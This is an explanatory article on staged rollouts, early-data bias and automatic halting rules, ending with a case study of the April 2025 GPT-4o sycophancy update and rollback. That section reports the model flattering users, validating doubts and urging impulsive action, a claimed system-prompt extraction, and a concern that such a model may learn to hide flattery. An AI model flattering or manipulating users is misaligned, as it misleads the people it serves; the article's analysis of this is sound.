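# Halting or reversing a staged AI rollout when early data may mislead

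## How staged rollouts work and why early data mislead

A staged rollout releases a change to a product in steps. The operator gives the new version to a small share of users, machines or places, watches what happens, and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. Most large software companies work this way, and AI developers often do the same with new models and features. Engineers also call the first stage a canary group, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas.

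Early data are everything the operator learns from the first stages: complaints, expert impressions, incident reports, and telemetry (data a running system sends back about its behaviour and use). A staged rollout works only if these data resemble what the full release would produce. If they don't, the operator may halt a release that was sound (a false alarm) or continue one that was harmful (a missed harm).

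### From first stage to full release

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run online services, gives the example of a faulty new version that fails 20% of the requests it receives. If every user gets it at once, 20% of all requests fail, but if it receives only 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 1% and the company can withdraw the version before most users notice.

But an overall failure rate of 1% is easy to miss among errors from other causes. Google's engineers therefore compare the first stage with a control group, the users or machines still on the old version, over the same hours. Comparing the new version with the week before is riskier, because people use a service differently at weekends and on working days even when it hasn't changed.

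Random assignment makes the comparison cleaner still. In an A/B test, chance decides which users get the old version and which the new one, so a difference too large to be noise must come from the change itself. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, describe how Microsoft runs such a test inside each stage of a rollout. Their recommended stages look roughly like this:

| Stage | Who gets the change | Number of users | Duration | Condition for moving on |
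|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfood | Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | People use the feature, and no basic measure such as the crash rate worsens by more than about 10% |
| Internal | Employees who use the product regularly | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | The same 10% limit, and no fall in use of the product |
| Insiders | Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | Gains on the feature's own measures and no harm on the others |
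| Production | General users | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | Gains on the feature's own measures or on signs of long-term success, sometimes against losses elsewhere |

The small stages are meant to catch only large faults because they have too few users to detect smaller ones. To detect a relative change Δ in a measure with average μ and standard deviation σ, an A/B test needs about 16σ²/(Δμ)² users in each group. Detecting a change half as large therefore takes four times as many users. In Microsoft's staff trials of Office, a week was enough to detect a 10% change in one crash measure. A second week lowered that only to about 8%, since few new users arrived. In the production stage, the smallest detectable change is usually 0.5% or less.

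At the end of each stage, or sooner if something looks wrong, the operator has four choices. It can widen the release. It can wait, leaving current users on the new version while more data arrive. It can pause, either by not widening the release further or by suspending the service, while people examine the evidence. Or it can roll back, returning users to the earlier version. "Halt" covers both a pause and a rollback. Google advises operators to proceed when the canary and control groups have similar error rates and, when the rates are too far apart, to pause and roll back or call in a person. Some companies automate the check with sequential tests, which let them test the data repeatedly without raising the false-alarm rate above a set limit.

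Rolling back restores the old version, but not whatever the new one has already destroyed.

### The October 2018 Windows update

Microsoft ran into this problem with an update to Windows 10. Microsoft's *How to get the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* (2018) described a cautious plan. Automatic installation would begin in the weeks after the 2 October launch, starting with devices that a machine-learning model predicted would update smoothly. Advanced users who didn't want to wait, whom Microsoft calls "seekers", could install the update on launch day by clicking "Check for updates". Windows Insiders, volunteers who run unfinished versions, had been testing it for months.

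Some seekers then found that their documents were missing, and Microsoft paused the rollout after two days. According to Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018), users reported actual data loss in one in 10,000 installs. Those affected had earlier redirected a standard folder, such as Documents, to a new location without moving all the old files. After the previous update, people with redirected folders had complained about empty duplicate folders, so Microsoft added code to remove them. Together with another change, that code deleted the original folders and any files still in them.

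Insiders had reported the same thing before launch. Ed Bott, who searched Microsoft's feedback app for the ZDNet article *Microsoft halts rollout of Windows 10 October 2018 Update*, found a three-month-old entry headed "Files deleted!!!!". Accounts differ on why nobody acted on such reports. Thurrott's *Microsoft Has A Software Quality Problem* points out that most of them had only three to ten votes from other users, and infers that Microsoft probably never noticed them. Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers saw the reports but mistook the problem for an older, harmless fault that logged people into a temporary account, where their folders only looked empty. Windows Central's account is likelier, since its sources had some knowledge of events, while Thurrott's is a guess from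 vote counts.

On 9 October Microsoft sent a corrected version to Insiders and added a way for them to mark how severe a problem was. The public release restarted on 13 November, again going to seekers first. In *Resuming the rollout of the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* (2018), Microsoft promised a slower pace than for the previous update.

The 0.01% figure counts only reports, so it leaves out anyone who lost files and didn't report it. It also describes seekers, who may well redirect their folders more often than other users. But even a rate this low matters at Microsoft's scale. Microsoft's *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) gives the number of active devices as over 700 million, and 0.01% of 700 million is 70,000.

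### Random error and unrepresentative data

A small first stage can mislead by chance alone. If a fault would strike 2% of all users, a random group of 200 might easily contain one or eight affected users instead of the expected four. This random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of users halves it.

Unrepresentative data differ systematically from what the full release would produce, and collecting more of them doesn't remove the difference. Suppose a fault affects 2% of heavy users and 6% of light users, and only heavy users join the first stage. As more of them join, the estimated fault rate gets closer to 2%. If heavy users make up 30% of all users, the rate in the full release would be 4.8%.

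Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States are a well-measured case of misleading data, because official records later showed the true rate. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys. One recruited people through Facebook and got about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, with a tiny stated margin of error. A panel of only about 1,000 people, recruited by postal address and given internet access if they lacked it, was about 4 points off.

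A 17-point error is about what a random sample of nine people would typically produce on a yes-or-no question on which opinion splits evenly, since a random sample of n people typically misses by about 0.5/√n. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the 250,000 responses in April 2021 were worth fewer than 10 random ones. Readers of the survey couldn't rely on the trend either, because the error had been only a few points in January and grew from month to month.

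An A/B test that randomly divides the first-stage users shows how the change affects those users, but the result may not hold for everyone else. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (Wong, Nettiksimmons and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in phone apps. An experiment that needs the latest version of an app can only enrol people who have already updated it, and they may be unusually keen or active.

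### Five sources of unrepresentative data

The most common reason early data mislead is probably that people who adopt a new version quickly tend to differ from those who adopt it later, which statisticians call the early-adopter effect. *Causal Inference in Repeated Observational Studies* (von Brzeski, Taddy and Draper, 2015) followed 10.5 million eBay users through a year with seven releases of one product. The first people to upgrade were always the most active, so average activity on each new version started high and fell as slower adopters arrived. When the researchers studied Version 9 by itself, their estimates depended on how they set up the model. One implied that activity would have been 12% lower without the release, another that it would have been 35% higher. They then modelled all the releases together. Because different users had been early each time, the researchers could separate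 the effect of being early from the effect of the software, and they found that Version 9 had made almost no difference (0.2%).

Volunteers' opinions can be skewed in the same way as their activity. In 2017 Microsoft tried a new default view in Word for Android, and most of the Insiders who sent comments liked it because it made editing easier. But in the A/B test, Xia and colleagues found that engagement rose only among the 30% or so of users who had created or edited a document, and fell among the rest, who only read. The team then redesigned the feature.

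The first stage may also run under different conditions from the full release. Google gives the example of a fault that appears only under heavy load, which won't show up in a trial at a quiet hour.

Some trials are too short. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) list this among several such reversals in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, though the industry experts they convened thought reversals were rare. The paper cites an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. This is good evidence about ordinary product changes but weaker evidence about harmful ones, because companies usually end experiments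 that look bad and so seldom learn how they would have turned out.

A proxy measure is something easy to count that stands in for what the operator cares about, and a poor one can improve while the product gets worse. Sigerson and colleagues mention an experiment in which Bing deliberately made its search results worse. Users put more effort into refining their queries, and anyone who mistook that for enthusiasm would have preferred the worse version. Over time, though, users came back less often.

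Finally, reports may be missing. *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (Gupchup, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of a new rating screen in Skype, Microsoft's calling service, in which user ratings seemed to rise by 8%. A bug had stopped the new version from sending in poor ratings, and the difference disappeared when the team fixed it and repeated the test. A 13% gap between the two groups in how much telemetry went missing had revealed the problem, which is a reason to compare the groups' missing reports before interpreting the results.

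Early data can make a change look better or worse than it is. The early YouTube figures were a reason to halt a change that later did well, and the Skype figures were a reason to keep one that did nothing. An operator who distrusts only good news, or only bad news, will not correct for both errors.

### When to halt

How sure of harm should an operator be before it halts? That depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the release is harmful, L the cost of continuing a harmful release, and C the cost of halting a sound one. Continuing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pL. Halting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Halting is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is to say when

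p > C/(C + L).

Nobody knows L or C exactly, but the threshold depends only on their ratio. If a missed harm is four times as bad as a false alarm (L = 4C), the operator should halt the release whenever the probability that it is harmful exceeds 20%, even if it is probably fine.

Suppose that 5% of releases like this one turn out to be harmful, so the odds of harm are 1:19, and that an alarm goes off. If the alarm goes off for 80% of harmful releases and 10% of harmless ones, it is eight times as likely when a release is harmful. It therefore multiplies the odds of harm by eight, to 8:19. The probability of harm, p, is now 8/27, or about 30%, which is over the threshold, so the operator should halt.

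Now suppose the first stage consists of devoted users who complain about almost any change. The alarm still goes off for 80% of harmful releases, but also for 40% of sound ones. Because it is only twice as likely for a harmful release as for a sound one, the odds of harm rise to 2 to 19, and p is about 9.5%. The operator should not halt, even though the alarm is the same as before.

A larger L reverses the second answer. If a missed harm is twelve times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/13, about 7.7%, and 9.5% is enough. The answer changes at L = 9.5C. Above L = 19C, the threshold is below the 5% the operator started with, so widening the rollout would be a mistake even without an alarm, until good evidence lowers p.

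So far the operator has had to choose at once. Waiting is better than halting or continuing immediately when new data could change the decision and the expected saving exceeds the loss from waiting. In the first case, with p at 30% and L = 4C, the expected loss is about 0.70C from halting now and 1.19C from continuing. Suppose another week would bring a second, independent check that, like the first, raises an alarm for 80% of faulty releases and 10% of sound ones. The operator would halt after an alarm, which raises p to 77%, and continue otherwise, since p would drop to 9%. The expected loss from a wrong decision would then be about 0.31C, so waiting is worthwhile if the week's losses are less than about 0.40C, including the delay to a release that may be sound and any harm to people who already have it. A small first stage limits that harm, but for harms such as lost files, a pause that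 also protects those users is a better way to wait.

The second check has to be independent of the first, and unrepresentative data do the most damage when it isn't. The same devoted users would keep complaining whether or not the release was harmful, so the operator could spend another week collecting their complaints without changing p, the probability that the release is harmful. Useful new data come from different users or conditions, or from a different measure.

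### What a clean first stage rules out

Often there is no alarm, and the operator can use the rule of three to judge how reassuring that is. If an event has not occurred in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no events in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives rn = 2.996, so r is about 3/n.

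A trial with 300 users and no lost files is thus still consistent with a file-loss rate of up to 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.01%, the rate Microsoft reported, takes 30,000 users without losses. At that rate, a group of 300 would have had only a 3% chance of including anyone who lost files.

The cases have to be independent, so 300 sessions by three people don't count as 300 cases. The operator must also find out when the event happens. If one victim in ten reports a loss, the operator needs about ten times as many users for the same assurance.

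The limit applies only to the population that the operator sampled. Suppose one user in a hundred redirects a folder. A random trial of 30,000 people would include about 300 of them, and if none lost a file, the upper limit on that group's risk would still be 1%. If the trial left them out, it would put no limit on their risk.

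## Automatic halting rules at Meta, Netflix and Uber

Large operators release too many changes for people to judge each one. At Uber, changes to thousands of services go live without anyone watching, according to the company's *Controlling the Rollout of Large-Scale Monorepo Changes*. Such companies rely on halting rules, which are conditions set in advance under which software pauses or reverses a rollout. The engineers who write a rule must choose what it measures and how bad a reading must be to trigger it.

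### Meta's Service Health Checker

At Meta, every change to live code or settings must pass the Service Health Checker. After a set waiting time and before the rollout widens, this program runs a series of health checks on the machines that already have the change (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026, *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*).

Each check starts with a query for a measure, such as the share of requests that fail. The engineer responsible for the service writes the query once, without naming any machines. At each stage, the deployment software fills in the machines that have received the change and similar ones that can serve as a control group. The same check therefore works whether the change has reached 1% of machines or a whole region.

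Thresholds turn the readings into a pass or a fail. A static threshold sets a fixed limit. In one of the paper's examples, a service fails if it uses more than 90% of its processor capacity or if more than 1% of requests end in an error. A comparison threshold limits how far the new version's readings may differ from the control group's. KL and colleagues prefer comparisons for faults that build up slowly or depend on traffic, because a static limit would either fail the service in every evening rush or be too loose to catch real faults. The engineer also decides in advance what the checker should do when readings are missing, the problem that misled the Skype team.

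Finally, each check lists the stages at which it applies, so engineers can skip it where the groups are too small. Suppose 0.5% of a healthy service's requests normally fail and the limit is 1%. If the first stage has handled only 50 requests, one error puts the failure rate at 2%, so a sound version would fail the check 22% of the time.

When a check fails, most of Meta's deployment systems roll back to the previous version. Others pause and call an engineer. Either way, the service's owner receives the name of the failed check and a link to the readings.

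### Why engineers ignore noisy checks

KL and colleagues consider a check that keeps raising false alarms worse than no check, because engineers stop investigating it. Each false alarm also delays the releases queued behind it and takes up the on-call engineer's time, and some engineers eventually request the check's deletion. At Meta, some false alarms came from thresholds so tight that ordinary fluctuations crossed them, and others from groups that were too small. Some came from problems in another team's service, which the check's owner couldn't fix. Even good checks became outdated as the service around them changed.

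Meta began measuring how accurate its checks were rather than loosening every threshold, which would have reduced false alarms but let more faults through. Every day a program compares the checker's results with what happened afterwards. If an engineer releases the same change again after a rollback, for instance, that suggests the change was fine. Engineers can also test a proposed check on the past 30 days of data to see which real incidents it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. Improving the default checks helped most overall, since most service owners never changed them.

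The company-wide false-alarm rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7% in one year. To test the automatic count, two senior engineers classified 500 randomly chosen failures by hand and found that the count understated the rate by 0.5%. If that means percentage points, the difference is two or three of the 500 failures and could easily be due to chance.

KL and colleagues don't say what the 2.7% is a share of. Since the engineers examined failed checks, it is probably the share of failures that were false, not the share of sound releases that set off an alarm. A sample of failures can't show how many harmful changes passed the checks, and they give no figure for those. A company can reduce its false alarms by checking less strictly. The replays against known incidents are some evidence that Meta didn't do this, but only for the kinds of fault it already knew about.

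### Why repeated looks inflate false alarms

Two groups can differ by chance, so many operators use a statistical test to compare them. If the old and new versions are equally good, an ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but only if the operator runs it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand.

Engineers want to check a rollout's data constantly, because the sooner they find a fault, the fewer people it affects. But each check gives random variation another chance to cross the halting threshold, and the rollout stops the first time it does. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Repeated checks of the same growing dataset overlap, so the probability rises more slowly, but a false alarm still becomes almost certain if the checks continue long enough.

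*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix were running ordinary tests repeatedly in this way. The researchers simulated pairs of groups with no difference between them and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two ordinary tests at the 5% level raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of 100 simulations. The sequential test the researchers had developed for Netflix raised none.

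### How Netflix's sequential test works

One of Netflix's main measures is PlayDelay, the time between pressing play and the start of the film. Its average can stay the same while the longest delays get longer. Those delays fall on people with slow connections, who are already the most likely to leave. Lindon and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of delays between groups.

For every possible delay x, the test calculates the share of observed delays that are no longer than x. This share is only an estimate of the true one, so the test draws a band around it, with a margin of ε on each side. If the bands for the old and new versions fail to overlap at any x, the test concludes that the versions differ. For someone who looks only once, after n observations, the margin is

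ε = √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

where α is the accepted probability that the true distribution lies outside the band at some point. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm to 5%, each group's band gets half of it, so α = 2.5%.

A band that has to hold at every look must be wider. A simple way to build one is to divide the accepted risk among the looks. If α is 5%, the band may fail with probability 3.0% after the first observation, 0.76% after the second, 0.34% after the third, and so on in proportion to 1/n². These probabilities add up to 5% even if the test never ends. Netflix uses a narrower band with the same guarantee, which the statisticians Steven Howard and Aaditya Ramdas derived:

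ε = 0.85 √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms. If the two versions are identical, the probability that a test using this band *ever* raises an alarm is at most the limit the developer chose, however often anyone checks the results. But the 5% limit is a convention and, unlike the cost threshold for halting, does not depend on how bad each mistake would be.

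Because of this guarantee, the sequential test needs between three and four times as much data as the one-look test to detect the same difference. With 1,000 observations in each group and a 5% limit, the one-look bands separate when the two shares differ by 9.4 percentage points at some delay, but the sequential bands separate only at 17.8 points.

For serious faults this hardly matters, because Netflix gets data quickly. In one trial, a bug stopped films from playing on several kinds of device. The test compared the intervals between successful starts in the two groups and raised an alarm at the stricter 1% level after 11.08 seconds. In another trial, films were slow to start on the new version, and the test raised an alarm after about 65 seconds. The median delay had risen by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds. Netflix's earlier method, an ordinary test at a planned time, would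 have needed half an hour or more in each case.

Clearing a sound release takes longer. No amount of data can prove that two versions are exactly alike, so the developer sets a tolerance, and the test ends once it can rule out any larger difference. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points and a 5% limit, the test requires at least 82,000 observations in each group.

Other operators may need other tests. In *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, Schultzberg and Ankargren draw on their experience at Spotify and advise choosing a test based partly on whether data arrive in batches or as a continuous stream.

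### Uber's three ways of widening a release

If no alarm goes off, the operator still has to decide how fast to widen the release. There may be no alarm only because too few people have the new version. Uber estimates that it takes about 18,000 users to rule out, with 90% confidence, a 3% worsening in a measure that averages about 0.8. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system for Uber that combines a sequential test with a separate rule for choosing the size of the next stage.

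Their sequential test calculates how much more probable the data are if the versions differ than if they don't, averaged over a range of possible differences. When there is no difference, this ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1 and its expected value stays there. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. So if the versions don't differ, an alarm set to go off when the ratio reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off, no matter how often anyone checks.

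This assumes that the observations are independent. Someone who opens the app ten times in a week supplies ten related observations. When Zhao and colleagues ignored this in tests on Uber's data, the false alarm rate rose above the 5% limit. They brought it back down by dividing users into ten random subgroups and using these to estimate how much the average varied.

To widen a release, Uber's engineers can choose among three methods:

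- **Time-based.** The engineer fixes the stages beforehand, for example 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% of users on successive days, and the release widens on schedule unless an alarm goes off. Everyone knows what will happen when, but the schedule ignores the data. It may widen the release while the evidence is still thin, or hold it back when the evidence is already good.
- **Power-based.** The engineer names the smallest change worth detecting and how reliably the test should detect it, such as an 80% chance of catching a 2% change within a week. The system then gives the next stage as many users as that requires. If the new version already seems to be doing more damage than that, fewer users will be enough to confirm it, and the system keeps the next stage smaller.
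- **Risk-based.** The engineer sets a limit on harm and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. The system widens the release as fast as that allows.

Suppose Uber accepts a 10% chance of losing trips from more than 1,000 users. From the data so far, a feature's estimated effect on the share of users who take a trip is zero, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The true loss then has a 10% chance of being more than 1.28 points, so about 78,000 users can have the feature at the next stage (1,000/0.0128). If more data halve the standard deviation, that number of users doubles.

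Zhao and colleagues tried the methods on a week of real data. For each method, they ran 200 trials in which both groups had the same version and 200 in which they artificially changed one group's results by about 5%.

| Method | Average hours to detect the added change | Average hours to full release with no change added | Trials with the added change in which harm exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
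| Time-based, slower | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Time-based, faster | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk-based method was the fastest in both kinds of trial and came close to the 10% risk that the researchers had set. But the results cover only one feature and one measure, and the researchers note that the ranking could change in other settings. They recommend starting with the time-based method, which is easy to build and safe enough for most purposes. That seems right for ordinary features, but where a fault could do serious damage, the risk-based method has the advantage of requiring someone to state beforehand how much harm is acceptable.

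### The pooling error

Widening a rollout can distort the comparison between versions even when users are assigned at random. Crook, Frasca and colleagues (2009), in *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web*, warn that operators who widen a test gradually can easily pick the wrong version. Microsoft, where the research took place, gives a simplified example in its slides (2009). A website has a million visitors a day, and its owner wants more of them to "convert", for instance by buying something. On Friday 1% of visitors get the new version, and on Saturday 50% do.

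| | Friday | Saturday | Both days pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20,000 of 990,000 (2.02%) | 5,000 of 500,000 (1.00%) | 25,000 of 1,490,000 (1.68%) |
| New version | 230 of 10,000 (2.30%) | 6,000 of 500,000 (1.20%) | 6,230 of 510,000 (1.22%) |

The new version converts better on each day but worse over the two days combined. People convert more on Fridays, whichever version they see, and about two thirds of the old version's visitors came on Friday, compared with only 2% of the new version's. The pooled figures therefore compare mostly Friday visitors with almost entirely Saturday ones. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, would lead an operator who looked only at the totals to halt a good release.

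The error can also favour the new version. In *Analyzing Experiments with Changing Cohort Allocations*, Levin (2021) simulated a test at Yelp, the review site, in which the two versions were equally good. The new version went to 10% of visitors in winter, when 15% of people asked for a quote for work on their home, and to 50% in spring, when 30% did. Pooling the two seasons gave the new version a rate of 27.5% and the old one 20.4%. With slightly different numbers, a harmful version would have looked better than the old one.

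Levin corrects for this by calculating each version's rate separately for each stage and then averaging the stages, weighting each by its total number of visitors. In his simulation, this gives both versions a rate of 22.5%. In Microsoft's example, the two days count equally, so the new version gets 1.75% and the old one 1.51%. Uber avoids the problem by keeping the control group the same size as the group with the new version at every stage until the final release, so both groups contain the same mix of days.

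The mix of users also changes between stages, since the most active tend to arrive first. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) simulates a fantasy football site that raises the new version's share from 10% to 50% halfway through a week. Frequent visitors do better with the new version and occasional visitors do better with the old one. Pooling the data from both stages leads the operator to release the worse version. Using only the final stage's data would not prevent this, because most of the frequent visitors have already joined by then.

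In the blog's simulations of the same setting, an algorithm that kept moving new visitors to whichever version seemed to be winning usually picked the wrong one. It produced fewer sign-ups than an ordinary A/B test in 267 of 300 runs.

### Heavy-user bias

A short test overrepresents frequent users even if its shares never change. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, imagine a website with 200 users. Half come every day, and the other half have a 50% chance of coming on any given day. A one-day test will include about 150 people, two thirds of them daily users.

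In this example the imbalance soon fades, since nearly everyone has visited after a week. But real products also have people who use them once a month or less. Someone with a 1 in 30 chance of visiting on any day has only a 38% chance of appearing in a two-week test. Wang and colleagues show that when there are many such people, the resulting error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of days the test runs, so doubling its length only about halves the error.

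Because the error shrinks in this regular way, researchers can estimate and remove it. If a is the true effect and b/k is the error after k days, the test measures a + b/k. Multiplying this by k and subtracting k − 1 times the result for k − 1 days cancels b and leaves a. In simulated two-week tests with a true effect of 0.333, this correction reduced the average error from 0.022 to about 0.002. When the researchers added a novelty effect, so that the new version's benefit wore off with use, the correction reduced the error only from 0.037 to 0.013.

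The correction uses data from people who appeared during the test. It can adjust for having too few users of a certain kind, but a two-week test may include nobody who returns after months away, in which case the correction can't account for a fault that affects only those users.

### Effects that change with the share of users

An A/B test assumes that what happens to one user doesn't depend on which version other users have. Recommendation systems often break this assumption because they learn from what people choose. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe the problem at Roblox, a platform where people play games made by other users. A new recommender with 1% of the traffic learns mainly from choices that people made under the old one. Game makers have no reason yet to adapt to it, and a multiplayer game that it promotes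 may attract too few players at once to be fun. All three conditions can change when the new recommender gets 100% of the traffic.

Zheng and Zhao report that a new format for the pictures advertising each game made no clear difference in A/B tests on two separate groups of users, but improved results after launch. They suggest that game makers had redesigned their pictures to suit it. Some changes to the ranking of recommendations also did better after launch than in testing. They don't say how large these gains were or how the company measured them, so this is fairly weak evidence. It does fit the mechanism, though, which could also hide harm during testing. If a recommender rewards sensational material, creators may not produce more of it until the recommender reaches most of the audience.

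The cleanest remedy is to train each version only on data from its own users, with groups of equal size, but this takes a lot of resources. A check that takes fewer resources is to include a stage with a 50% share and see whether the effect has grown since the smaller stages.

Even that check can fail when users affect one another directly. Suppose a messaging feature makes each person who has it 1 point happier, but also makes people less happy as their friends get it, by 3 points once all their friends have it. At full release everyone is 2 points worse off. In a test with a 50% share, people with the feature are down by half a point (1 − 1.5) and people without it are down by 1.5, so the feature appears to add a point. It also appears to add a point at a 1% share, because the friends' effect is the same in both groups and cancels out when they are compared.

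Chen and Li (2024) prove in *Just Ramp-Up* that, in models of this kind, repeating a stage at the same share barely reduces the error. Combining stages with different shares reduces it more, because the combined data show that everyone was worse off when more people had the feature. The improvement can be modest. In the messaging example, pooling a 2% stage with a 50% stage gives an estimate of about +0.1, when the truth is −2. In Chen and Li's simulations, models that use data on who is connected to whom gave better results.

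Chen and Li recommend the pooling that Crook and colleagues warn against. Pooling works in Chen and Li's model because they assume that nothing else changes between stages, but the Friday and Saturday figures show how it can mislead when something does. An operator who sees the control group getting worse as a release widens can't tell from that alone whether the release or the season is the cause. Comparing the control group with a region where nobody has the new version would help separate the two.

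### Harms that nobody measures

A sequential test limits how often chance raises a false alarm on a chosen measure, but it doesn't protect against harm to anything else. Netflix's PlayDelay, for example, is recorded only for films that start. If a new version stops a tenth of films from playing, the version may well pass a test of PlayDelay. Netflix can catch the fault because its engineers also count successful starts.

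Meta has a similar problem when a change to one service damages another team's service while the changed service's own readings stay normal. The company now searches past data for services whose readings tend to move together. When one of them is changed, it runs the checks for the connected services too. This helps with connections that already appear in past data.

The easiest things to measure may not show whether a machine-learning model is doing its job. Uber starts each new model on a small share of traffic and monitors the quality of its predictions, but the triggers it lists for automatic rollback are error rates, response times and processor use. A model can stay within all those limits while its answers get worse. Better measures of what users do may not catch the problem either. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that had passed its A/B test.

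## The ChatGPT update that users liked in testing, April 2025

The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, much more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had some warning of this before launch, but it conflicted with the company's test results.

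### The evidence before launch

OpenAI updates a model by training it further. The model answers sample prompts, and the company scores the answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and trained it on fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

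For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then A/B tested these on some of its users. The clear winner was a version that staff called HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

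HH also did well in most offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts and no real users. But none of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, prohibited flattery. OpenAI's researchers were still working on a sycophancy test, while Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

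The warning came from expert testers on OpenAI's staff, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". According to OpenAI, some of them thought the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test reports. The employees spoke months later and may remember the warning as clearer than it was. Still, three people recalled the same channel, which is fairly good evidence that someone had identified the problem before launch.

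OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had done well in evaluations and an A/B test. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers.

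### Release and rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Who had the update |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began the rollout | A growing share of users |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completed the rollout | Everyone |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong | Everyone |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions | Everyone, with the new instructions |
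| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began a rollback that took about 24 hours | A shrinking share of users |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback finished for free users | Paying users, for a few more hours |

The main monitoring period began only after everyone had the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. Microsoft's engineers recommend two to four weeks for the last stage of a rollout, but OpenAI took about two days.

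A pause at 5% would have limited exposure to about 25 million people a week. OpenAI would probably still have found the fault, because complaints from users revealed it, and 25 million people can produce plenty of those. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, and examples like this spread quickly on social media. The people in the A/B test had raised no such outcry, probably in part because people in an A/B test usually don't know that they have a different version. On launch day, by contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had updated GPT-4o, so users knew what to blame. A small stage is more likely to produce useful complaints if the people in it know what has changed.

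OpenAI's first remedy was a new system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. Changing it requires no retraining, so the company could do it in one night. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted both the old and new prompts. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that telling a model not to flatter may only teach it to avoid flattery that people would notice. A patch like this can reduce harm while engineers prepare a rollback, but it also makes the remaining fault harder to see.

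The rollback returned users to a version from late March, which staff called GG. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had already said were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. The company had therefore been using a faulty version as its control group, so its A/B test could show whether HH was better or worse than GG but could not reveal faults they shared. The same reporters link ChatGPT's validation of users that spring and summer to a number of mental-health crises.

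### Why a larger A/B test would not have helped

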